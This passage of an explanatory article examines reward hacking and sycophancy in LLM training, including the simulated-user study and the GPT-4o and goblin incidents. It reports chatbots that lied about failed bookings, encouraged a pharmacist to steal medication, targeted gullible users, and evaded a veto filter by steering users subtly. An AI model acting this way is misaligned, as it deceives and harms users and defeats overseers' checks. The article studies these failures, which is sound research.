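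This seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF raised approval without improving accuracy. But Chandna and colleagues also attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, which their own results don't support. In another run, they removed the information again but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. Either the newer model or the new prompts had already removed that pattern, and they did not test which. They argue that the original result is fragile in either case.

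They also did not repeat the human evaluation. The model in the rerun was still wrong 28% of the time, and without that evaluation we can't tell whether its wrong answers are more convincing than the ones before training. They did not rerun the task-specific reward either, although it has the same gap. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense, unreadable code. They did not retrain that model, but said they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect.

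The original team replied in the forum version of the critique. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, since the study was about what happens under flawed supervision. They also say they never prompted the model to deceive, showed it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. In their account, withholding the story imitated judges who have no time to check a long text, as in earlier research on supervising AI systems. They add that truncation is common in popular training software and among companies that can't afford to train on long texts. They write that "intentionality is a spectrum" and stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

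Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in one of those earlier studies had other help, including debates between models and a tool for verifying quotations. The original paper also mentions neither the truncation nor the missing story. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, adds that papers citing the study had assumed its set-up was natural.

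The defence is right on one point, which is that nobody taught the model to fabricate the statistics that real people believed. The question-answering results support the claim that when neither the policy nor the reward model can check the facts, training for approval can make wrong answers more persuasive to people in a hurry. That claim is narrower than the paper's title. It still matters because raters outside the laboratory also judge answers they can't verify. But the 24-point rise in the false-positive rate is not an estimate of the effect of RLHF in a commercial product.

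### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Carroll, one of the three critics, had already co-led an experiment on approval from users instead of paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the reactions of simulated users. They used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which trains on single responses marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which don't compare pairs of responses.

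The training ran in rounds, much as a company might train a chatbot on live use. In each round, the chatbot held many short conversations, and a second language model, told to put itself in the user's position, rated each reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They trained the chatbot on these examples, then had the updated version talk to more users. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

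Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-talk, a user describes a harmful habit or temptation, such as drinking, gambling or theft, and wants encouragement.
- In booking-assistance, a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The booking tool always fails, but the user can't see the error.
- In action-advice, a user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. If the user goes ahead, the simulation makes the experience a pleasant one, which can raise later ratings.
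- In political-questions, a user asks about a political topic in a way that reveals an opinion.

The main chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training. At first it behaved well except in some of the action-advice conversations, and it tended to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings, and the behaviour grew more extreme as training went on. It told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was "a clever one", and advised her to watch the inventory. When bookings failed, it claimed they had gone through or tried to talk users out of the trip. It left out the dangers of risky choices and agreed strongly with political views, however extreme. Three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

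Williams and colleagues deliberately built the flaw into the feedback, but the behaviour that exploited it emerged without being designed. They also knew exactly what earned a high rating, whereas outsiders investigating a product incident usually have to guess the reward from the model's behaviour.

### Targeting a small minority

In those runs, harmful replies could win approval from every simulated user. This is implausible for therapy-talk, where many real people would prefer an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users into a "gameable" group, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and a group who did not. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with a memory feature might keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

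Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in users who could be manipulated into giving positive feedback, even when they made up only 2% of users. It gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The researchers showed this with two users who differed only in their character traits and got opposite advice.

A made-up example shows how training can teach a chatbot to target a small minority. Suppose encouragement gains 3 rating points with the 2% of users who are gameable and loses 3 with anyone else. A chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would lose an average of 2.88 points by encouraging everybody (0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3), so training would push it towards honest advice. A chatbot that could tell them apart could gain 3 points with each gameable user by encouraging only them, and lose nothing with the rest. This would raise the average rating across all users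 by only 0.06 points, which a developer could easily overlook. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find, on average, two bad ones.

The chatbot didn't need to be told who was gullible. In follow-up runs, half the users were gameable and Williams and colleagues changed the clues:

- With no notes, the chatbot could still pick up hints in what users wrote. When the hints were faint, it struggled to tell the groups apart from one message but managed easily with two turns of conversation.
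- When both groups opened with identical messages, only later replies could reveal the difference. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others, so mistaken identification also harmed people outside the target group.
- When the notes differed only in favourite colour, it learned that users who liked red were gameable and users who liked blue were not. It learned this faster than it had learned from descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because a safety-trained model takes extra care with someone described as gullible.

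The colour result suggests that deleting sensitive traits from a chatbot's memory would not prevent targeting, because the chatbot can use any detail that correlates with generous ratings as a cue.

Paid raters are harder to target than users. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages and stored history give the model information about that user.

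### Safeguards that failed or backfired

As a safeguard, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety datasets into every round of training, but found little reduction in harm even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data. The added data did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

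The tests missed most of the harm because they did not contain the cues that set off the targeted behaviour. Training often left the scores unchanged even when every user was gameable, and when only 2% were, the chatbot scored the same as before training. Yet the bad habits did spread beyond the exact situations used in training. For example, a chatbot trained only on action-advice also lied about bookings.

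Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In booking assistance, the vetoes made the remaining harm harder to detect. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by remarking on the weather at their destination. The veto model missed many of these replies, even though its input included the failed tool call and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

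In therapy-talk and political-questions, the veto model caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful because it learned from the borderline ones that got through. A filter judges each conversation separately, so training can still reinforce a slight harmful tendency shared by the conversations that pass.

Williams and colleagues also asked one trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost never led it to withhold harmful advice. The chatbot nearly always justified the advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. These justifications may not show how it arrived at the advice, because written reasoning can be unreliable and the instructions put unusually strong emphasis on explaining its motives.

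### How far the simulation can be trusted

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the simulation are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and taking up a harmful habit doesn't reliably make people happier with their chatbot. They reply that they meant to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. This defence relies heavily on the targeting result, which requires only a few users to give feedback like that of the simulated users. Some people reward validation, some rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and nobody can accurately rate a booking without knowing that it failed.

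That is a reasonable defence of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could find such users in real data, where ratings are sparse, noisy and left by people with many different motives. The simulated users were also more uniform than real ones, since one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced all the ratings in three of the four settings. The chatbot was trained from the same model. As with gold models, some of what the chatbot learned to exploit may be a quirk of Llama rather than a weakness that people share. The targeting experiments don't resolve this, because Williams and colleagues decided in advance which users would reward bad advice.

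A trial with real people would give stronger evidence, but Williams and colleagues considered it very costly and ethically doubtful because it would mean repeatedly deploying a chatbot that might encourage drug use or violence. Instead, they said that the human evaluations by Wen and colleagues "add credibility" to their own results. They reasoned that anonymous raters should be harder to game than users, so the effect on raters was probably a conservative estimate of the effect on users. Carroll's later critique weakens that support, though Carroll does not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues look to production systems trained on user feedback for evidence that this has happened in practice.

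## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company saw that the new version was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to curb the behaviour quickly. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

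OpenAI published two accounts of the update within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, said that the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, and added that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier.

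### The explanation OpenAI proposed

After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains each new version by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. Staff often test many small changes to training separately and then combine them in a single model.

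The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thought this had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

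A hypothetical example shows how testing each change separately could miss such an effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one. One change adds 0.20 to the flattering answer's score, and another adds 0.15. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads, by 0.10 or 0.15. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, and optimisation can turn a small lead into a strong tendency to flatter, as in the business-plan example.

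It is less clear how new OpenAI's use of the thumbs data was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, his commentary on the second account, Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. In its first account, though, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models. The two statements are consistent if OpenAI had already used the ratings in some other form and made them a separate reward only in April.

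### Why the review missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, had experts try the model, checked its safety, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. The safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance.

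The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit item in their testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting its metrics over the expert testers.

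The A/B test was also a poor check on this change. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure. If training had taught the model to win thumbs-up by flattering people, the flattery would have counted as an improvement in a test that used thumbs-up. Only the expert testers in the review judged the behaviour by a different standard, and they had no numbers to compare with the test results.

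### Do people's choices favour agreement?

OpenAI has not reported retraining the model without the thumbs reward, and nobody outside the company can do so. But other researchers have examined whether human feedback favours agreement, as it must for the explanation to hold.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. The model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on unseen pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset. The crowdworkers favoured truthful replies as well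 as replies that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chances of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but they scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The false replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

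Sharma and colleagues also tracked sycophancy during the training of Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, repetition of the user's mistake decreased. A reward model that slightly favors agreement can therefore increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on what else it rewards and how the training uses it.

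Agreement is often the right response, so people may prefer agreeable replies because the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid before scoring how much each reply agreed, across three datasets of human choices. The margins below are the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

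| Dataset | Who chose | Margin, all claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets the most common result was a tie, and the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like flattery. Chatbot Arena is the closest to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings because its voters write their own prompts. Its voters showed a large preference for agreement when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, which is where agreement does harm. That fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues that people are more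 easily swayed when they judge answers to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their users, models and instructions, and the overall margin in favor of agreement is larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Formal work by Shapira and colleagues supports OpenAI's idea that changes can combine to make a model agree more often. Under light training, the change in how often a model agrees is proportional to the covariance between agreement and reward over the starting model's answers. When a developer adds reward signals together, their covariances with agreement also add. A primary reward that disfavours agreement can therefore outweigh a thumbs reward that favours it, until the primary reward loses enough relative weight.

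Shapira and colleagues also work out what people's choices must look like for the learned reward to favour agreement. Take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer to the same prompt, and average the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one:

B = average of log( P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred) )

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's choices, agreeing answers earn the higher average reward exactly when B is positive. They can win most comparisons and still earn less on average. Suppose people compare a single correcting answer with ten agreeing ones. They prefer nine of the agreeing answers by 55% to 45%, which gives log-odds of 0.20 each. They find the tenth grotesque and reject it 99% of the time, which gives log-odds of −4.60. The average of the ten log-odds, B, is about −0.28, so the correcting answer earns more than the agreeing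 answers do on average.

A developer who checked only that average would wrongly conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy. If the model starts out agreeing half the time and gives each of the ten answers equally often, stronger training, with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, raises agreement to about 87%. The policy drops the grotesque answer and keeps the nine that people mildly like, so raters' strong dislike of one kind of flattery gives little protection against the others.

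Shapira and colleagues also found in their experiments that a model became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning on a reward model. They note that public accounts such as OpenAI's are consistent with this explanation but do not establish the mechanism. Their theory covers false beliefs and choices between two replies, whereas ChatGPT's thumbs ratings apply to single replies and much of the trouble in April concerned feelings and decisions.

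AI graders can introduce similar pressure. In its first account, OpenAI warned that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a similar idea by having Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the grades twice for each value, once emphasising the value and once its opposite.

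After 1,000 steps, all 20 models trained to show a value agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts, by an average of 2.95 percentage points. The gap had grown from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had searched for values likely to produce the effect. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

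### What sycophantic answers do to people

A thumbs reward can teach sycophancy only if people approve of sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how readily 11 widely used models take the user's side, then tested whether people approve in three experiments with 2,405 participants. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had ruled that the poster was in the wrong.

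In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from that forum and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or told them they were at fault. One of these experiments also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot over eight turns. The approving replies made participants feel more in the right, by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments, and reduced their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28%, 21% and 10%. Neither a warmer tone nor the supposed author significantly changed these effects.

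Participants nevertheless preferred the approving chatbot. In an earlier preprint of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which covered two of the three experiments, they rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it 6 to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Such responses would raise the sycophantic model's scores in an A/B test that measures ratings and usage. Participants didn't seem to notice the flattery, since they called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one.

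However, the comparison is harsher than the one ChatGPT's users faced. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore combine the effects of flattery and condemnation, and a tactful, candid chatbot might have lost fewer points for quality. In April, ChatGPT's users got a more flattering version of an assistant that was already fairly agreeable. Cheng and colleagues based the disputes in their first experiment on cases where the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had sided with the poster. GPT-4o already tended to affirm users before the April update, and restoring an earlier version would not have removed that tendency.

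### The case for earlier training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) challenge the usual explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Three separate tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed a user's opinions, and protected a user's self-image when giving personal advice.

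Training on human or AI preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. On the personal-advice test, Tülu 3's score rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during that stage, then fell to 73.7% with preference training. In OLMo 3, echoing of opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in the last stage, which used a programmatic reward.

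Yang and colleagues also looked for a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Preferred answers activated it more than rejected ones in all three model families, so the preference data favoured sycophancy. But the fine-tuning data activated it about as strongly on average, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

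These results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger models that had been through preference training generated many of the example answers used in fine-tuning. Some of the apparent effect of fine-tuning may therefore come indirectly from other companies' preference training.

The study mostly explains why assistants are sycophantic in general, but the April incident was a sudden change between two versions of one product. Training that both versions shared can't explain that change. However, each update involves new post-training, and OpenAI's list of changes included "fresher data" as well as the thumbs reward, so example answers could have caused part of the shift. OpenAI's hedged account doesn't rule this out.

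### Hack, weighting error or popular demand

OpenAI does not use the term "reward hacking" in either account. It describes a set of rewards whose balance went wrong, which would mean the model optimised what its developer asked it to. Yang and colleagues go further, arguing that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible than users' preferences.

The same failure can be both a weighting error and a hack, because a hack usually requires a mistake in the reward. OpenAI valued the thumbs ratings because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". If the model got better ratings by endorsing impulsive decisions, it raised its score without giving the help that the ratings were meant to detect. The weighting error would then explain why the hack worked. This reading depends on OpenAI's proposed mechanism, which the company offered as an early assessment.

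A different objection is that nothing was hacked, because users got what they liked. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the approving chatbot, and so, apparently, did the people in OpenAI's A/B test. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure to model them. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the strongest version of this case. It argues that asking people which response is better cannot separate better answers from merely agreeable ones, and concludes that sycophancy is a structural feature of such training that no amount of preference data can remove.

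Human feedback does not always reward agreement. Annotators for Community Alignment penalised agreement with invalid moral claims, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues examined favoured correction on most prompts. The design of the feedback matters, including who gives it and about what. People may also like a single reply without wanting an assistant that always responds that way. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback for two days after the rollout, then withdrew the model because of what it saw. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A person may enjoy a reply that supports quitting a job and resent the assistant a month later, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating records only the first reaction.

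Treating the incident as a hack of user approval is therefore reasonable, but OpenAI has not shown how much of the shift came from the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and some users may have approved of the model's new manner even after thinking about it.

### What OpenAI changed, and how models measure now

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch evaluations and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B test results are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, invite volunteers to try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback and to train the model explicitly away from sycophancy. It did not say in either account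 whether it had dropped the thumbs reward.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more exact correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement is

λ = β log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative. Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. They prove that this correction moves the model as little as possible from ordinary RLHF, but they have not trained a model with it. It also needs a reliable detector of unwarranted agreement, and a policy trained against a detector may learn to exploit its errors.

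In a comparison from October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4, on 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message contained a claim whose validity they had annotated in advance. The rate at which models failed to challenge claims that warranted correction ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near zero. The comparison did not include the newest flagship models of autumn 2026. The automatic grader's judgements matched those of human experts on 92.9% of 99 examples.

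The models gave way most often to users who signalled that they did not want disagreement, at an average rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for users who invited disagreement.

OpenAI had said that user memory made sycophancy worse "in some cases", but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. In the same tests, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, much as a memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between profile and message. When a long conversation about science, mathematics and code separated the profile from the message, inappropriate agreement was only 2.42 points higher than with no profile or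 conversation. The profiles were synthetic and complete, while real memories are often patchy, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to profiles rather than what happens in ordinary use. The effect needs no further training, unlike the targeting of receptive users in the simulated-user experiments.

The same model can score very differently on different sycophancy tests. The finished SmolLM3 model in Yang and colleagues' study scored 42.6% on abandoning correct answers, 74.5% on personal advice and 91.7% on echoing opinions, where 50% would be neutral. A developer that used only the first test could approve a model that echoes nearly every opinion its users express.

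## Habits in ChatGPT traced back to training rewards

A year after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published a more detailed investigation of a much less serious habit its models had developed, putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful style. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists user-reported phrases such as "sensible little goblin" and "ovens are filthy little goblins".

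The habit did little harm, but it was unusually easy to measure, because a computer can count a word in millions of responses without anyone judging whether the responses are good.

### From complaints to a suspect

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to check those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

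GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, mentioned the creatures even more often. This time OpenAI noticed that the mentions clustered among users who had picked ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Choosing a personality adds instructions to the system prompt. The Nerdy instructions described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

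Dividing a group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives its rate relative to the ChatGPT average:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT (26.7 / 0.34).

OpenAI argues that a fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. That is fair, but the habit's concentration doesn't show that training caused it, because the prompt asks for playful language and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI accepts that the prompt "partially explained the quirkiness", but it suspected training because the mentions seemed to increase from one model release to the next.

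### Auditing the reward

During reinforcement learning, a model can write several responses to the same problem. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same problem that contained neither word. Using the same problem matters because creatures are more likely to come up in some problems than in others. Responses to a request for a fantasy story, for example, might both mention goblins and score highly for style, so the words would be correlated with high scores even if they had no effect on the reward.

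The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audit's datasets.

The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, not of responses, and it doesn't measure the size of the advantage. In the other 23.8% of datasets, the words made no difference or lowered the score. It takes at least 21 datasets to get 76.2%, with the words raising the score in 16 of them. If there were exactly 21 independent datasets, a reward with no overall tendency to favour the words would still score them higher in 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a fluke is somewhat more likely than that because OpenAI picked out this reward for looking unusual.

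The advantage could have been small. Under the formula for the best possible policy, a rare goblin metaphor becomes about 2.7 times as common (a 172% rise) if it raises the score by β, the weight of the KL penalty, and little else changes. With a hypothetical β of 0.05, a bonus of only 0.05 would produce this rise, and a bonus that size is easy to miss when reading individual scores. OpenAI's actual reward may have used a different scale.

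The audit also does not show exactly what the reward favoured. Two responses to the same problem differ in more than one word, and the one that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout. A reward for playfulness would then score it higher even if the word "goblin" did not raise the score. One could test this by changing only "little goblin" to "little nuisance" and scoring the response again, but OpenAI does not report doing so. Training could have spread the word in either case, because reinforcement learning makes the whole rewarded response more likely, including parts that did not raise its score.

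### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions occurred without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions increased in responses with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it.

Suppose goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt rose from 10 to 30 per 1,000 responses. If the rate elsewhere started 78 times lower and also tripled, it would rise from 0.13 to 0.38 per 1,000. A developer testing only the default personality would have to notice one extra mention in about 4,000 responses.

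Habits can transfer this way because the same parameters produce the responses for every personality, and the system prompt is only part of the input. Training on the Nerdy reward adjusts those parameters to make playful text more likely after the Nerdy prompt, and the reward does not discourage the same text after other prompts. Bad habits spread in a similar way in the experiment with simulated users.

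OpenAI says the habit can also spread through training data. Playful responses earn a high reward, and some of them mention a creature. The model then mentions creatures more often, and OpenAI uses some of its writing as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the whole example, including the creature. This stage doesn't require a reward for creatures, so the habit can continue after the original reward is removed. In Yang and colleagues' study, larger models may have passed on sycophancy in the same way.

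OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search shows that the habit could have spread through this data, but not how much it did. There is better evidence for transfer during reinforcement learning, because OpenAI saw the two rates rise together.

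### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which removed the prompt that had set off most of the creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. The words then appeared less often, but the model itself had not changed. For later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered examples containing them out of the training data.

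GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. Such an instruction suppresses a habit without removing it from the model. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. It became public when OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub. OpenAI published its explanation the same week, along with a command for running Codex without the instruction.

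### How far the evidence goes

The audit shows that a specific reward favoured the words, and the training curves show that the words became more common during training, including where the reward did not apply. This is good evidence that the reward contributed to the habit, and it is much more direct than the evidence OpenAI published about the GPT-4o update.

OpenAI could test the link properly by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and counting how often each mentions goblins. It has not reported doing this. Its fixes can't isolate the reward's effect because it removed the reward and filtered the data together, so if the next model never mentions goblins, the filter alone could be the reason. OpenAI's account also reports no results from a model trained after the fixes. GPT-5.5 doesn't settle the question either, because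 its extra mentions of goblins could have come from reused training examples, and OpenAI does not say whether the model's training still included the Nerdy reward.

Outsiders can confirm that the models talked about goblins, but they can't check the reward scores or training curves. Only OpenAI has that data, and it chose which figures to publish.

It is also unclear how much human feedback was involved. Mother Jones reports that the reward came from human evaluators who ranked responses, but OpenAI does not say in its account who or what produced the scores. They could have come from a reward model fitted to human choices or from an AI grader given a description of the personality. If an AI grader produced them, the closest parallel would be Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with AI grades for values such as supportiveness.

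### A hack or a side effect

OpenAI does not call the goblin metaphors reward hacking. It blames the reward, saying that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures". As with the GPT-4o update, a faulty reward doesn't rule out reward hacking. Whether this was reward hacking depends on whether the metaphors served the reward's purpose, which was to make the Nerdy personality playful.

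An occasional goblin metaphor probably deserved its score under the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming. The metaphor stops being playful when the same user sees it repeatedly, but a reward that scores one response at a time cannot measure this. Every response might deserve its score while the model as a whole becomes tiresome. Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of reward hacking has the same limitation, because it treats a policy's true reward as an average over separate attempts at a task, and repetitiveness is not a property of any single attempt.

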